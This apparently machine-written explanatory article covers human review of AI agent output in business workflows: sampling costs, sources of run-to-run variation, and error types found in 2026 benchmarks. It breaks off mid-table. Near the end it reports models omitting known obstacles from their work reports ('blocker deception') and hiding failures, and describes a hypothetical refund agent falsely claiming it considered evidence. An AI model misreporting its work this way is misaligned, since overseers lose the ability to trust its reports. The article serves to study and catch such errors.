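# Human review of AI agent output in business workflows: how often to sample and what errors look like

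## Why agent output needs continuing review

An AI agent is software, built around a language model, that chooses its own steps and uses tools to complete a task. In a business, the tools are mostly other programs, such as a customer database, a payment system or an e-mail account. For example, an agent that handles refunds reads the customer's message, looks up the order and compares it with the refund policy. It then pays the refund, refuses it, asks the customer a question or passes the case to an employee. In human review, a person checks some or all of these finished outputs against the facts and the policy.

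Companies automated business workflows long before language models existed, using rule-based automation, which is software that follows fixed, written steps. One common form, robotic process automation (RPA), uses scripts to operate other programs' screens. In *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, Weber (2026) distinguishes agents from conventional workflows by who or what sets the order of the steps. In a conventional workflow, the designer sets the order in advance, possibly with branches. Products that vendors now call agents plan several steps themselves, and the user sees only the outcome.

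Rule-based automation gives the same output for the same input, so its errors repeat. A script that reads the wrong column does so in every case until somebody corrects it, and a script that passes a test today will pass it tomorrow if nothing around it has changed. An agent may fail tomorrow even under the same conditions. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* that code fixes the behaviour of conventional software, whereas tests of a language model can only sample its behaviour. Review therefore has to continue for as long as the agent is in use.

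At a hypothetical company, an agent settles 2,000 refund cases a week. A person takes 6 minutes to review a case, at a cost of $4, and catches 80% of the errors in the cases reviewed (the catch rate). An error that takes effect without being caught by a reviewer (an escaped error) costs the company $200 more than a caught one. Reviewing every case would take 200 hours a week, about the work of five full-time people, and cost $8,000, and one error in five would still get through.

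### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first assigns a score to every token it could write next. The software divides the scores by a setting called the temperature, converts the results into probabilities and uses these to draw one token at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a simplified example in which a customer-support agent has four possible next steps. At a temperature of 1, the agent has a 64% chance of looking up the order, a 20% chance of escalating the case, a 14% chance of asking for clarification and a 2% chance of denying the request. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of looking up the order to 87% and cuts the chance of denial to about 0.1%. At a temperature of 2, the chance of denial is 8%.

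A different token can lead an agent to make a different tool call, which returns different information and so changes every later step, whereas in a chat it often changes only the wording. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and led to different solutions.

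Even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest score, identical requests can produce different outputs because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the effect to the way servers group requests from many customers. The size of the group changes with the load on the server, which changes the order of the sums. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the resulting tiny differences can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores. In the lab's own test, reported in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80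 different outputs.

Engineers can make the arithmetic independent of the grouping, but this slows processing. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one request that needed this treatment cut its whole group's throughput by 56%, and suggests that the slowdown may be why such methods remain largely confined to debugging and verification. Variation also has causes other than grouping. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines the reuse of stored computations, and cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points. Coding runs by Bjarnason and colleagues show the effect on finished work. At temperature zero, one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the same 500 tasks, depending on the run.

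Changes in the data and services an agent uses also cause variation, independently of the model's arithmetic. If the refund agent handles the same request on Monday and again on Tuesday, the order record may have changed, the search of the policy manual may return a different passage, or the payment service may time out. Some of this variation is correct, since the outcome should change once the returned parcel has arrived. But repeating a request repeats the same task only if someone has also frozen the data.

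Updates to the model, the prompt or the surrounding software can change the error rate (the share of all outputs that contain an error) from one day to the next. In *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation*, Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues (2026) tested six models before and after IBM redesigned a system that turns plain-language requests into automation workflows, with eight runs per request. All six did better on format checks after the redesign, and five also got better at doing what the user had asked. The sixth, gpt-oss-120b, raised its pass rate on format checks from 82.8% to 97.8%, but the share of requests it satisfied, as judged by another language model, fell from 24.1% to 6.9%. It had often produced a valid workflow containing only a comment that the necessary actions were unavailable. An error rate that a company measured before such an update would not describe the system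 it runs afterwards.

### One success in k tries, and success in all k

Researchers measure this variation by giving an agent the same task several times. Two common measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k equals p^k. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten will almost certainly succeed at least once in 20 runs, but it has only a 12% chance of succeeding in all 20.

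The stricter measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer-service tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the benchmark's best-known result, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks but only 25% of the time when it had to succeed in all eight attempts. Such estimates need many runs. For an agent with 8 successes in 10 runs, *AgentWorld* (2026) estimates a 2.2% chance of eight successes in a row, because only one of the 45 ways to pick eight of those ten runs avoids both failures. The formula p^k, with p = 0.8 and k = 8, gives 17%. Ten runs are too few to show which estimate is more accurate, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds that real runs often aren't independent, although the formula assumes they are.

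In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) report a much larger measurement for business work. They wrote 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and a consulting firm's IT and personnel support, and ran each task 20 times per model. Software compared the company's final records with the correct ones, and a run failed if any change was missing, wrong or unnecessary. The table gives their counts for four models, and the last column is calculated from them.

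| Model | Success in a single run | Tasks passed 20 times of 20 | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed | Share of all failed runs that fell on never-passed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 | 14% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 score almost the same on single runs, but most of Claude Opus 5's failures occur in a fixed group of tasks, while GPT-5.4's are scattered across tasks it often gets right on other runs.

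The percentages will not carry over to a company's own cases. The records are synthetic, one unmet condition fails the whole task, and some of the variation may come from the simulated customer who answered the agent's questions. The refund agent normally handles each case once, so the number of errors in a week depends on the single-run rate. The all-k figure shows how reliably a passed test predicts the next run of the same task.

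### Intermittent and consistent errors

An intermittent error occurs in only some runs of the same task. For example, the refund agent might occasionally refund a whole order when the customer returned one item. A consistent error occurs nearly every time the agent handles a certain kind of case. If the agent's instructions still contain last year's rule for sale goods, it will get almost every refund on sale goods wrong.

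Repeating a run can expose an intermittent error because the answers disagree, but it may take many repeats. An error that occurs in 5% of runs has a 14% chance of appearing at least once in three runs and a 64% chance in 20. The repeats also have to take place in a test copy of the systems, so that the company doesn't, for example, pay the same refund several times.

Repeating a task does not expose a consistent error, because the runs agree with one another and are all wrong. They can all be wrong without being identical. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, with three attempts at each task. In one category, 11 of the 13 agents did not get any task right on all three attempts, and the best agent got 11% of tasks right all three times. At least one agent failed every attempt in that category, although its scores varied. Only a comparison with something outside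 the agent, such as the written policy and the order record, would reveal this kind of error.

Consistent errors also cluster in certain kinds of case. Failure rates can vary widely between categories. In the business tasks of Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 failed in 19% of retail runs and 50% of travel runs. An overall error rate can hide a category in which the agent is usually wrong. But a reviewer who finds one consistent error has a good idea where to look for the rest, and a corrected instruction may remove them all. Finding an intermittent error helps much less in locating others.

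### Four ways to arrange review

Under *approval before action*, a person must accept the agent's output before it takes effect. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, describe a small example in which a model edits a text and the workflow sends it to a reviewer by Slack or e-mail. The workflow publishes the text if the reviewer approves it, moves to a separate step if the reviewer rejects it, and escalates to a manager if the reviewer doesn't reply. Approval before action suits actions that are hard to reverse, but every case has to wait for a person. A company can require it only for some actions, such as refunds above a certain amount.

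In *review of exceptions only*, a person checks the cases that a rule or score has flagged, and the rest go through unreviewed. Tang and colleagues also examined such an invoice workflow. A model extracts the amounts and the vendor, ordinary code repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records, and a person decides the ambiguous cases. None of the automatic checks fully compares the extracted figures with the original invoice. A plausible but wrong amount can therefore pass without a flag, as can other silent errors, which leave an output looking complete and normal.

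*Sampling after the fact* lets the agent act and has a person review a selection of finished cases, ideally chosen at random. It delays nobody and can cost little, but an action such as a refund has already gone through by the time the reviewer opens the case. *Full review* covers every output, either before it takes effect or soon afterwards, but reviewers still miss errors.

Tang and colleagues examined 6,003 public workflows for n8n, a platform on which users connect applications and language models in a visual editor. Only 167 workflows (2.8%) had a human approval step between the model and an action in an outside system such as e-mail or a database. In 1,592 (26.5%), the model's output could reach such an action with no detected check in between, and in another 2,509 (41.8%) the only check was program logic. Error handling appeared in 1,829 workflows, but the researchers could link it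 to the model's output in just 684. Most of the error handling retried a failed step or continued despite the failure. These settings help when a service is down but don't catch errors such as a refund of the wrong amount.

These figures describe designs, many of them probably tutorials and templates, and companies keep their production workflows private. The method would also miss any review that the workflow file doesn't record, such as a supervisor opening 50 finished cases every Friday. Still, a study of program code had similar results. Weng and colleagues traced the model outputs in 40 popular open-source agent systems and found that 48% could determine what the program did next or were executed. Of these, 73% never reached a person. The programs had checks around 82% of the places where they called a model, but only 5.3% of those places met every requirement the researchers had derived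 for them. The existence of a check therefore proves little, and someone judging a company's controls should ask what each check compares with what.

### Catching errors and estimating their rate

Companies review agent output to catch and correct individual errors and to estimate the error rate. They need the error rate to judge whether the agent is good enough, whether an update has made it worse, and how much review it needs. A review process that works well for one of these purposes may work poorly for the other.

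Suppose 3% of the refund agent's outputs are wrong, or 60 a week. A reviewer who reads 200 randomly chosen cases, which costs $800, will see 6 of the errors on average and notice about 5. This review leaves about 55 errors uncaught, but it gives a useful estimate of the error rate. Finding 5 errors in 200 cases gives a rate of 2.5%, and dividing by the reviewer's 80% catch rate gives 3.1%, close to the true 3%. The estimate will vary by chance from week to week.

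If the company instead spends the same $800 on 200 cases flagged as doubtful, and these contain 30 of the 60 errors, the reviewer catches 24, about five times as many. But this result is a poor guide to the agent's overall error rate. Dividing the 24 errors by the 200 reviewed cases gives 12%, four times the true rate, while dividing them by all 2,000 cases gives 1.2%, less than half the true rate. The company will learn about the 30 errors among the unflagged cases only if somebody also reviews a random sample of those cases.

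## What errors in finished agent work look like

Researchers study agents' errors under controlled conditions using benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with known answers or written grading criteria. In several benchmarks from 2026, agents have to produce complete pieces of office work, such as a financial model, a market report or a production plan. The benchmark papers also include analyses of why attempts failed, which give a reviewer an idea of what to look for.

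### Wrong answers in financial models

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduced MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial spreadsheet from scratch. Finance experts wrote the tasks, each of which supplies a workbook with instructions, assumptions and a sheet of questions, most with numerical answers. The longest task would take a modeller with at least three years' experience an estimated 33 hours. The error analysis covers 20 agents, each pairing one of eight models with one of four kinds of surrounding software. Each agent attempted each task once.

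A program compared the agents' answers with the correct ones and counted the whole attempt as wrong if any answer was wrong. On tasks of medium difficulty or harder, the best agent got every answer right 59% of the time. Another 128 criteria covered things like whether labels are clear and whether a user can change the dates. Only 16% of the best agent's workbooks were both accurate and good enough on these criteria.

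Poeltl and colleagues sorted every attempt with a wrong answer by cause. Misread instructions accounted for 44%. For example, agents working with a two-weekly pay schedule paid the full monthly salary twice a month. Another 28% came from a lack of professional judgment, where the agent didn't follow a standard practice that a human expert would apply without being told. In one case, the agent compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it.

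The remaining causes have more to do with how the agent built the file. Delivery and technical failures (15%) include workbooks with every answer cell blank and files whose formulas show error codes when recalculated. Implementation errors (11%) are mistakes in carrying out a clear instruction, such as leaving out the last of 46 quarterly loan payments. In the final 2%, the agent let an implausible result pass. One agent allowed the share of customers using a product to grow past 100%, which made the estimated market about 50 times too large.

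The refund agent could make the same kinds of error. If the policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery and the agent counts from the order date, it has misread the instruction. If it pays a customer's fourth "empty parcel" claim in a month, it may have broken no written rule, but an experienced employee would have asked before paying.

The mix of errors changes as agents become more capable. Poeltl and colleagues compared 12 agents built on Claude and GPT models, which they call frontier agents, with eight built on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen models. Misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of the frontier agents' wrong attempts and 52% of the others'. Errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet caused 13% of the frontier agents' wrong attempts and 47% of the others'.

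These are shares of the failures, so they don't show by themselves whether the number of misreadings rose or fell. Suppose, hypothetically, that the weaker agents fail 60 of 100 tasks and the stronger ones 40. Misreading and poor judgment would then account for about 31 of the weaker agents' failures and 34 of the stronger agents', while building and delivery errors would fall from 28 to 5. In the actual results, the stronger agents also made far fewer building and delivery errors, but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgment.

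Some errors in finished agent work are harder for a reviewer to catch than others. Blank cells and error codes are easy to see, and software can find them. A reviewer can catch a misread instruction only by rereading the instruction, and an error of judgment only by knowing the field.

Different agents can also misread an instruction in the same way. In one task, agents had to model a company day by day over ten years and answer 130 questions. The correct answer to one question was the cash-flow movement in the company's share capital, 26.4 million, but seven agents gave the balance of the account, 933.6 million. Agreement between two agents is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

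A reviewer also cannot rely on the checks that agents build into their own workbooks, because most of these only compare the agent's figures with one another. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, as an average always does. In dozens of workbooks by several agents, the cell that summarizes all the checks could show "OK" while some of them were broken.

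A workbook with the right answers may still be unfit for use. Only one agent, running Claude Fable 5.1, answered all 130 questions correctly. But it had entered the dates and the ten-year period as fixed values, and its workbook broke when key inputs changed substantially. A company using it might get wrong figures after the next update.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) shows that a workbook can be mostly right and still fail. In its 321 tasks, an agent must complete, repair or chart existing business workbooks, with an average of 594 cells to change. In the financial modelling tasks, the best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, got 90% of these cells right on average, but the whole workbook was correct in only 34% of the tasks. In tasks that required finding and repairing errors, the figures were 50% and 12%.

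Spot checks of a long document can miss errors even when there are many. If 10% of the cells in a workbook are wrong, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 59% chance of finding no errors. Reporting the share of wrong cells would also make such work look much better than reporting the share of workbooks with errors.

An automated analysis of Claude Opus 4.6's failed runs in *SpreadsheetBench 2* attributed the failures mainly to inspecting too little of the workbook or changing the wrong cells. In a model of a bank, the agent wrote textbook formulas, such as total equity divided by the number of shares, but they referred to the wrong rows, and only 4.1% of the cells were correct.

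### The right solution to the wrong problem

Misunderstood tasks are also common in operations research, which uses mathematics to plan routes, staffing, production and the like. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 31 tasks from commercial projects in ten industries with a total value of $3.68 million. Each agent received the client's files and a short brief, with identifying details removed. It could also question a simulated client, a program that provided facts about the business but no technical advice.

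A hidden program checked whether the agent's plan obeyed all the client's rules. If it did, the program compared the plan with the one the client had accepted from human experts. The team tested 11 models, with five runs per task.

Plans that obeyed all the rules scored between 97% and 101% of the quality of the experts' plans, depending on the model. But the share of plans that obeyed all the rules ranged from 45% to 88%, so most of the agents' shortfall came from plans that the client could not have used.

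The researchers checked the agents' logs and final files by hand to find where each error began. Programming and delivery mistakes were the largest category for only two of the 11 models, at about a third of their errors. For Claude Opus 5, 43% of errors concerned fixed rules that a plan had to obey. For Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3, about 70% concerned either the goal of the plan or the handling of uncertain information.

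A program that uses the wrong goal or rules can still run perfectly and produce plausible figures. Suppose a client wants as few late deliveries as possible, but the agent minimises the distance driven. The routes may well be the shortest possible, and recalculating them would only confirm this. To find the error, the reviewer has to compare the goal and rules the agent used with those the client gave.

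The agents also asked 87% to 98% of their questions, depending on the model, before writing any code to solve the problem. For some models, the few later questions were much more likely to resolve a specific problem. A reviewer can look for points the instructions didn't cover and check what the agent assumed.

### Missing and invented content

The agents in MBABench-2.0 received the figures they needed with the task, but in much office work an agent first has to find them. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates file systems for five employees of an internet company, including a logistics manager and a product manager. The 20,476 files include old drafts and several versions of the same document.

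The team wrote 388 tasks and tested agents on 100 of them. A language model graded the results against an average of 19 yes-or-no criteria per task and assigned a type to each failure. The best agent met about 60% of the criteria, while human experts, who could use agents as tools, met 80.7%.

In most failures, the output left out essential information or the agent reasoned wrongly, for instance when adding up figures, sorting them or linking data from different files. Wrong formats and flawed procedures were rare. Agents also had particular trouble working out which files were derived from which, so they could base a plausible summary on an outdated version.

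A person who reads only the finished report can't tell what is missing from it. The reviewer needs to know which files were current and needs a list of what the report should contain, preferably written before they read it.

When agents fail to find a fact, they sometimes make one up. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 94 tasks from seven companies to test 14 combinations of agent products and models from early 2026. Programs graded some of the tasks, for example by comparing an agent's choice of job candidates with the company's interview decisions. A language model graded others against written criteria. The team then sorted the failures in about 130 results by cause.

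In the benchmark's 11 technology research tasks, about 35% of the failures came from imprecise retrieval, where the agent found the right field but not the specific papers or facts the task required. About 30% came from outdated facts presented as current. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to report on a recent funding round of Harvey AI, a company that serves lawyers, but gave figures from an earlier round, about $300 million raised at a valuation of about $3 billion. The correct figures were $160 million and $8 billion.

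The answer included no warning that the figures might be old, and the same error appeared in two agent products that used the model.

The remaining failures in the technology research tasks came from giving up a search too early (about 15%), mixing up the details of different sources (10%) and overlooking bad news (10%). In a task on start-ups, no model reported the distressed sale of Robin AI, because none had searched specifically for business failures.

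Agents can also put a correct figure in the wrong place. In finance tasks that required combining tables from several documents, Lu and colleagues found cases where an agent had swapped two companies' revenues. The rate of such errors was about 5% in tasks with fewer than 20 data points and about 25% in tasks with more than 100. A reviewer who only confirms that a number occurs somewhere in the source would miss these errors.

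Some purchasing tasks had no solution because their requirements conflicted. In most responses to these tasks, the agents offered a "best effort" solution instead of reporting the conflict. To catch this, a reviewer has to check the proposed purchase against every requirement, including any the agent left out of its explanation.

### Early mistakes and late corrections

One wrong input can make everything that depends on it wrong. In clinical-trial tasks, Lu and colleagues asked agents to calculate the dates of patient visits. An agent that chose the wrong first day also got all the later dates wrong. In investment reports, an agent that assigned a company to the wrong industry then estimated the wrong market and chose the wrong companies for comparison.

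When a long report is built on a wrong input, such as the wrong start date or industry, its parts still agree with one another, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Checking inputs like these is more useful. Other long reports contradicted themselves. For instance, a report might give a market's size as $50 billion in one section and $80 billion two pages later.

In *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when information changes while an agent is working. With 13 experts, they reconstructed 11 real projects in fields such as finance, law, auditing and drug safety, and divided them into 150 subtasks. New documents and client feedback arrived along the way, and each agent had to keep working with its own earlier files. An automated grader scored the subtasks and the final package of documents. Experts agreed with the grader on 93% of 478 grading decisions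 about one agent's final packages.

In a financial review of a company, new feedback corrected a payment from 48.4 million to 42.5 million yuan. An agent running the model GLM 5.2 recorded the correct amount in its note on changes but left the old amount in the spending schedule, so the calculations still used it. A reviewer who looks for the correction will find the note and may conclude that the agent has made the correction.

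Liu and colleagues found similar errors in other projects. In an audit project, an agent wrote in its summary that the completeness of the records was unverified, but left a claim in the detailed working paper that the sample was complete. All seven agents in that project responded to the review comments, but only four passed the check on whether they had carried the changes through to other documents, and only one passed the check on whether a reader could trace the changes across files.

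All seven agents scored lower on the final package than on the subtasks, by 11.3 to 18.5 points out of 100. The two scores use partly different criteria, but the gap suggests that reviewers need to check whether the final documents agree with each other, as well as approving each step.

The refund agent could make this error if a customer reports returning two items and then corrects the number to one. The agent might record the correction in the case notes but still refund two items. The reviewer has to check the payment to find the error.

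### Where the studies disagree

Format errors were rare in *Workspace-Bench*, but Lu and colleagues list them among six main kinds of failure in companies' tasks. They describe reasonable analyses that scored poorly because the next step in the workflow couldn't use the format, but give no overall share for such cases. The two teams may have meant different things by format, since a report can have the requested headings and still fail to load into the program that needs it.

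The results of *Workspace-Bench* and *DeliverBench* also differ on missing content. It was one of the two main failures in *Workspace-Bench*, but in *DeliverBench* every agent scored highest on completeness out of five qualities. Completeness averaged 75.8 points out of 100, compared with 58.7 for correctness and 54.4 for usability. The *Workspace-Bench* agents had to search through thousands of files, while the *DeliverBench* agents were mostly newer and received about 60 files per project. Either difference could explain the result. An agent that has to search for its material probably needs closer checks for omissions than one that receives a complete case file.

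The percentages can't be combined because the researchers counted different things. Poeltl and colleagues counted failed attempts. *Workspace-Bench* counted failed criteria, so one poor report could count many times. Wang and colleagues counted individual errors, and one attempt could contain several. They also identified the errors by hand, while language models assigned the error types in *Workspace-Bench* and *SpreadsheetBench 2*.

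The categories also overlap. Comparing a profit with a budget figure calculated on a different basis counts as poor professional judgment in *MBABench-2.0*, but it might count as a reasoning error in *Workspace-Bench*. Some categories describe why an agent went wrong, and others describe what is wrong with its output. A reviewer can usually tell that a figure is missing, but may have to guess whether the agent overlooked the file or misunderstood the request.

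### Error types a reviewer can look for

The table brings the studies' categories together and applies them to invented refund cases.

| Error type | Refund example | What the reviewer sees | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | The agent counts the 30-day limit from the order date instead of the delivery date | A complete decision with reasons | Reading the policy before the agent's explanation |
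| Poor professional judgment | The agent pays a fourth "empty parcel" claim in a month | A decision that breaks no written rule | The customer's history and a reviewer who knows the work |
| Wrong goal or missing rule | The agent picks the cheapest remedy, although the policy lets the customer choose | A correct calculation | Comparing the agent's goal and rules with the policy |
| Building or calculation error | The agent adds a return fee instead of deducting it | A plausible amount | Recalculating from the order record |
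| Technical failure | The amount is blank | An empty field or error code | An automatic check for empty or invalid fields |
| Missing content | The agent handles one of the two items in the customer's message | A closed case with no visible gap | A list of the customer's requests, made from the message |
| Invented or outdated fact | The agent uses last year's return fee | A precise figure without any warning | The current fee list and its date |
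| Right fact in the wrong place | The agent refunds the price of another item in the order | An amount that does appear in the order | Matching the amount to the returned item |
| Early mistake that spreads | The agent opens the wrong order | A case whose details all agree | Checking the order number first |
| Correction not carried through | The notes mention one item, but the payment covers two | A note with the correct number | The payment record |
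| Contradiction between parts | The e-mail promises $60 and the case record shows $40 | Two plausible documents | Comparing the amount everywhere it appears |
| Impossible request answered anyway | The agent promises an exchange for a discontinued item | A helpful solution | Checking the promise against the stock record |

A reviewer can spot the blank amount and the contradiction from the agent's output alone. To catch the other errors, the reviewer generally needs the customer's message, the policy, a company record or knowledge of the work, because the output can look normal.

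### Why these failure rates don't apply to routine work

The benchmarks deliberately include difficult tasks. About half of the MBABench-2.0 tasks are in its two hardest levels, and *Workspace-Bench* removed trivial ones. When a task in MBABench-2.0 relied on well-known methods, most agents answered all or nearly all the questions correctly, even at the hardest level. In one hard logistics task, every agent's answers were right. Settling refunds under a written policy probably has more in common with tasks that rely on well-known methods than with valuing a company.

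Strict scoring also raises the failure rate. If an agent had a 99.5% chance of answering each question correctly and its errors were independent, it would get all 130 answers right only 52% of the time. This is just an illustration, because errors in a real financial model are linked. A refund case, by comparison, involves far fewer steps that can go wrong.

Benchmarks can overstate how well agents would perform in daily use. Poeltl and colleagues repeatedly revised their instructions to remove ambiguities, whereas customers' messages are often incomplete or unclear. The mix of errors will also differ from that in benchmarks. For example, a refund agent that doesn't write spreadsheet formulas won't make formula errors, but it may often confuse two orders from the same customer.

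A company therefore has to measure the error rate and the mix of errors on its own cases. If 3% of the refund agent's outputs are wrong, reviewing 200 random cases a week for four weeks would turn up about 19 errors. That should be enough to show which types are common, but some rarer types in the table might not appear.

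## Errors that leave the output looking normal

Most of the error types in the table can occur without leaving any sign in the output. An agent writes its final text from the results of its earlier steps. If one of those steps went wrong and the agent did not detect it, the text may be as fluent and confident as usual, and a person who reads only the text would see nothing wrong.

### Queries that leave out records

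An agent typically answers a question about company data by writing a database query. The query picks out records with filters, such as "refunds paid since 1 May", and combines tables with joins, which match records by a shared identifier such as a customer number. The database rejects a query that refers to a nonexistent column, but a query with a missing filter or a wrong join usually runs and returns a result.

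*Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) uses "silent data subset" for plausible but incomplete results from a query that lacks a necessary filter, join condition or translation between identifiers. An omitted filter can also let in records that don't belong, such as cancelled orders. Joins go wrong when two tables have a column with the same name but different contents, such as account numbers in one and service numbers in the other. If access rights limit an agent to some of the relevant records and it doesn't mention the gap, its answer will be misleading.

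Suppose the refund agent looks up a customer's earlier claims by e-mail address. The customer has made three "empty parcel" claims but has since changed e-mail address, so the query finds none. The agent notes that the customer has no previous claims and pays the fourth claim.

Ahmed compared two agents in a very small test of 21 questions about invented company data. One ran its query directly. The other first checked the user's permissions, which customer the question meant, and whether the data could answer it, and it could refuse to answer. The first agent gave eight confidently wrong answers and the second gave none. On the questions that both answered, each was right 90% of the time, so the improvement came from refusing or stopping rather than from better queries.

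### A stated method that differs from the one used

Agents often explain how they reached an answer, but the explanation is written separately and may not match the query the agent ran. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who wants to compare regions by average revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. An agent may write that it excluded trial accounts although its query included them. It may also have used total revenue, or the calendar quarter instead of the company's financial quarter. In each case the answer is the name of a region and looks equally plausible.

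Dutta and Moharir use the term trace integrity to mean that a recorded computation supports the answer. The record must state the computation explicitly, in a form a program can run, and refer only to tables and columns that exist. The computation must perform the operations the user requested and give the same result when repeated on the same data. The final answer must follow from that result, and a reviewer must be able to inspect the whole record.

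One study tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions with known correct queries, using three different prompts. The model got 20, 22 and 24 answers right, but 35 of these 66 right answers came from queries that failed when a program compared them with the correct ones. Some of those 35 queries may have been correct, because the program can reject a valid query written in an unfamiliar way. One prompt had the model summarize its steps in plain language before writing the query. With that prompt, 83 queries ran, but only 67 answers were consistent with both the query and the summary.

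A wrong method that gives the right answer today may give a wrong one when the data changes. For example, a refund agent that wrongly counts the 30-day limit from the order date still decides correctly whenever a customer asks within 30 days of ordering. A reviewer who checks only whether the refund was due would pass all of those cases, but one who checks the calculation could see the fault in any of them.

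### Tools that return wrong data

An agent can also follow the right method but use a wrong value from one of its tools. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, describe a shopping platform user who mainly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. The tool that summarizes users' interests returned "local sports" for this person before an update and "blockchain" after it. The new value has the correct format, so no software reports a problem.

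To measure the effect of such errors, the team replayed recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows up to a chosen point and then let an agent finish the task. At each of 167 points, the agent received the correct value, a plausible wrong value or a visible failure such as an error message. The team tested ten models on all three versions. Depending on the model, agents completed 72% to 83% of the tasks with the correct value, 51% to 56% with a visible failure and 28% to 40% with a plausible wrong value.

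The agents noticed the wrong value and tried to address it in 21% to 34% of runs. They noticed wrong numbers more often than wrong categories. When a tool returned a category that was too broad or too narrow, they noticed the error in 10% of runs and completed 14% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong category looks odd only in context. For example, "blockchain" would look odd only to someone who knows what the user watches.

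Agents that noticed the problem often still failed. They succeeded 66% of the time when they called the tool again and 39% when they didn't. Some retrieved usable data and then misused it, for example by merging two topics when the task was to select one. The team also told three models to question every tool result before using it. All three noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but their success rates rose modestly at most, and Claude Opus 4.8's didn't rise.

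These percentages describe what happens after an error and don't show how often tools return wrong values in ordinary work. The test was also lenient in one respect, because the agent could always get correct data by repeating the original call, whereas a company's faulty tool may return the same wrong value every time.

Zhang and colleagues excluded outdated values from the test because the agent would have had no evidence that they were old. A reviewer who looks only at the agent's steps has no such evidence either. If the order system gives the refund agent last night's copy of an order that the customer changed this morning, the log will show the agent reading the old version correctly.

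### Failures the agent does not report

Sometimes a tool reports a failure, but the message never reaches a person in a recognizable form. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a case from the researcher's own personal-assistant system, which looks for common themes in about 290 notes every night. A malformed character made a request to a language model fail, and a logging mistake mixed the error messages into the data for the next step. A model then turned them into an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), which the system sent to the user as a routine digest.

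An agent may also leave out of its report an obstacle that it knows blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI tested for such omissions before it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses them as "blocker deception". Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the model for everyday work, so the omissions may affect routine tasks too.

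In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) repeats a press report that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but does not give the underlying rates. A rise from 1% to 2% of tasks would matter much less to a company than a rise from 20% to 40%.

The refund agent would make this kind of error if it couldn't open a customer's photo of a damaged item, approved the refund anyway and wrote that it had considered the customer's evidence. The failed attempt to open the photo would appear in the log of the agent's steps.

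An agent can also report an action that never took effect. For example, the payment service may time out on a refund agent's request, and the agent may still tell the customer that the money is on its way. The e-mail and the case note will agree, but the payment system will show no refund. Ordinary programs make this mistake too. In Wu's system, a scheduling program could report that it had installed a job when the operating system had rejected it.

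### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

Wu's study covers 22 incidents over eight weeks, from April to June 2026. The system runs about 40 scheduled jobs, using language models from eight providers, and sends the results to its owner through messaging apps. Wu included every incident that reached the live system, continued for a time while all automatic indicators looked normal, and ended with a full written investigation. Wu sorts them into five classes by how they escaped notice.

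| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live environment behaves differently from the test environment | 1, plus six smaller events | A messaging app folded messages longer than about 4,000 characters, which changed what the user saw |
| The design rests on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program expected the model's lines in a fixed order. When the model left one out, the later fields shifted and messages had the wrong titles |
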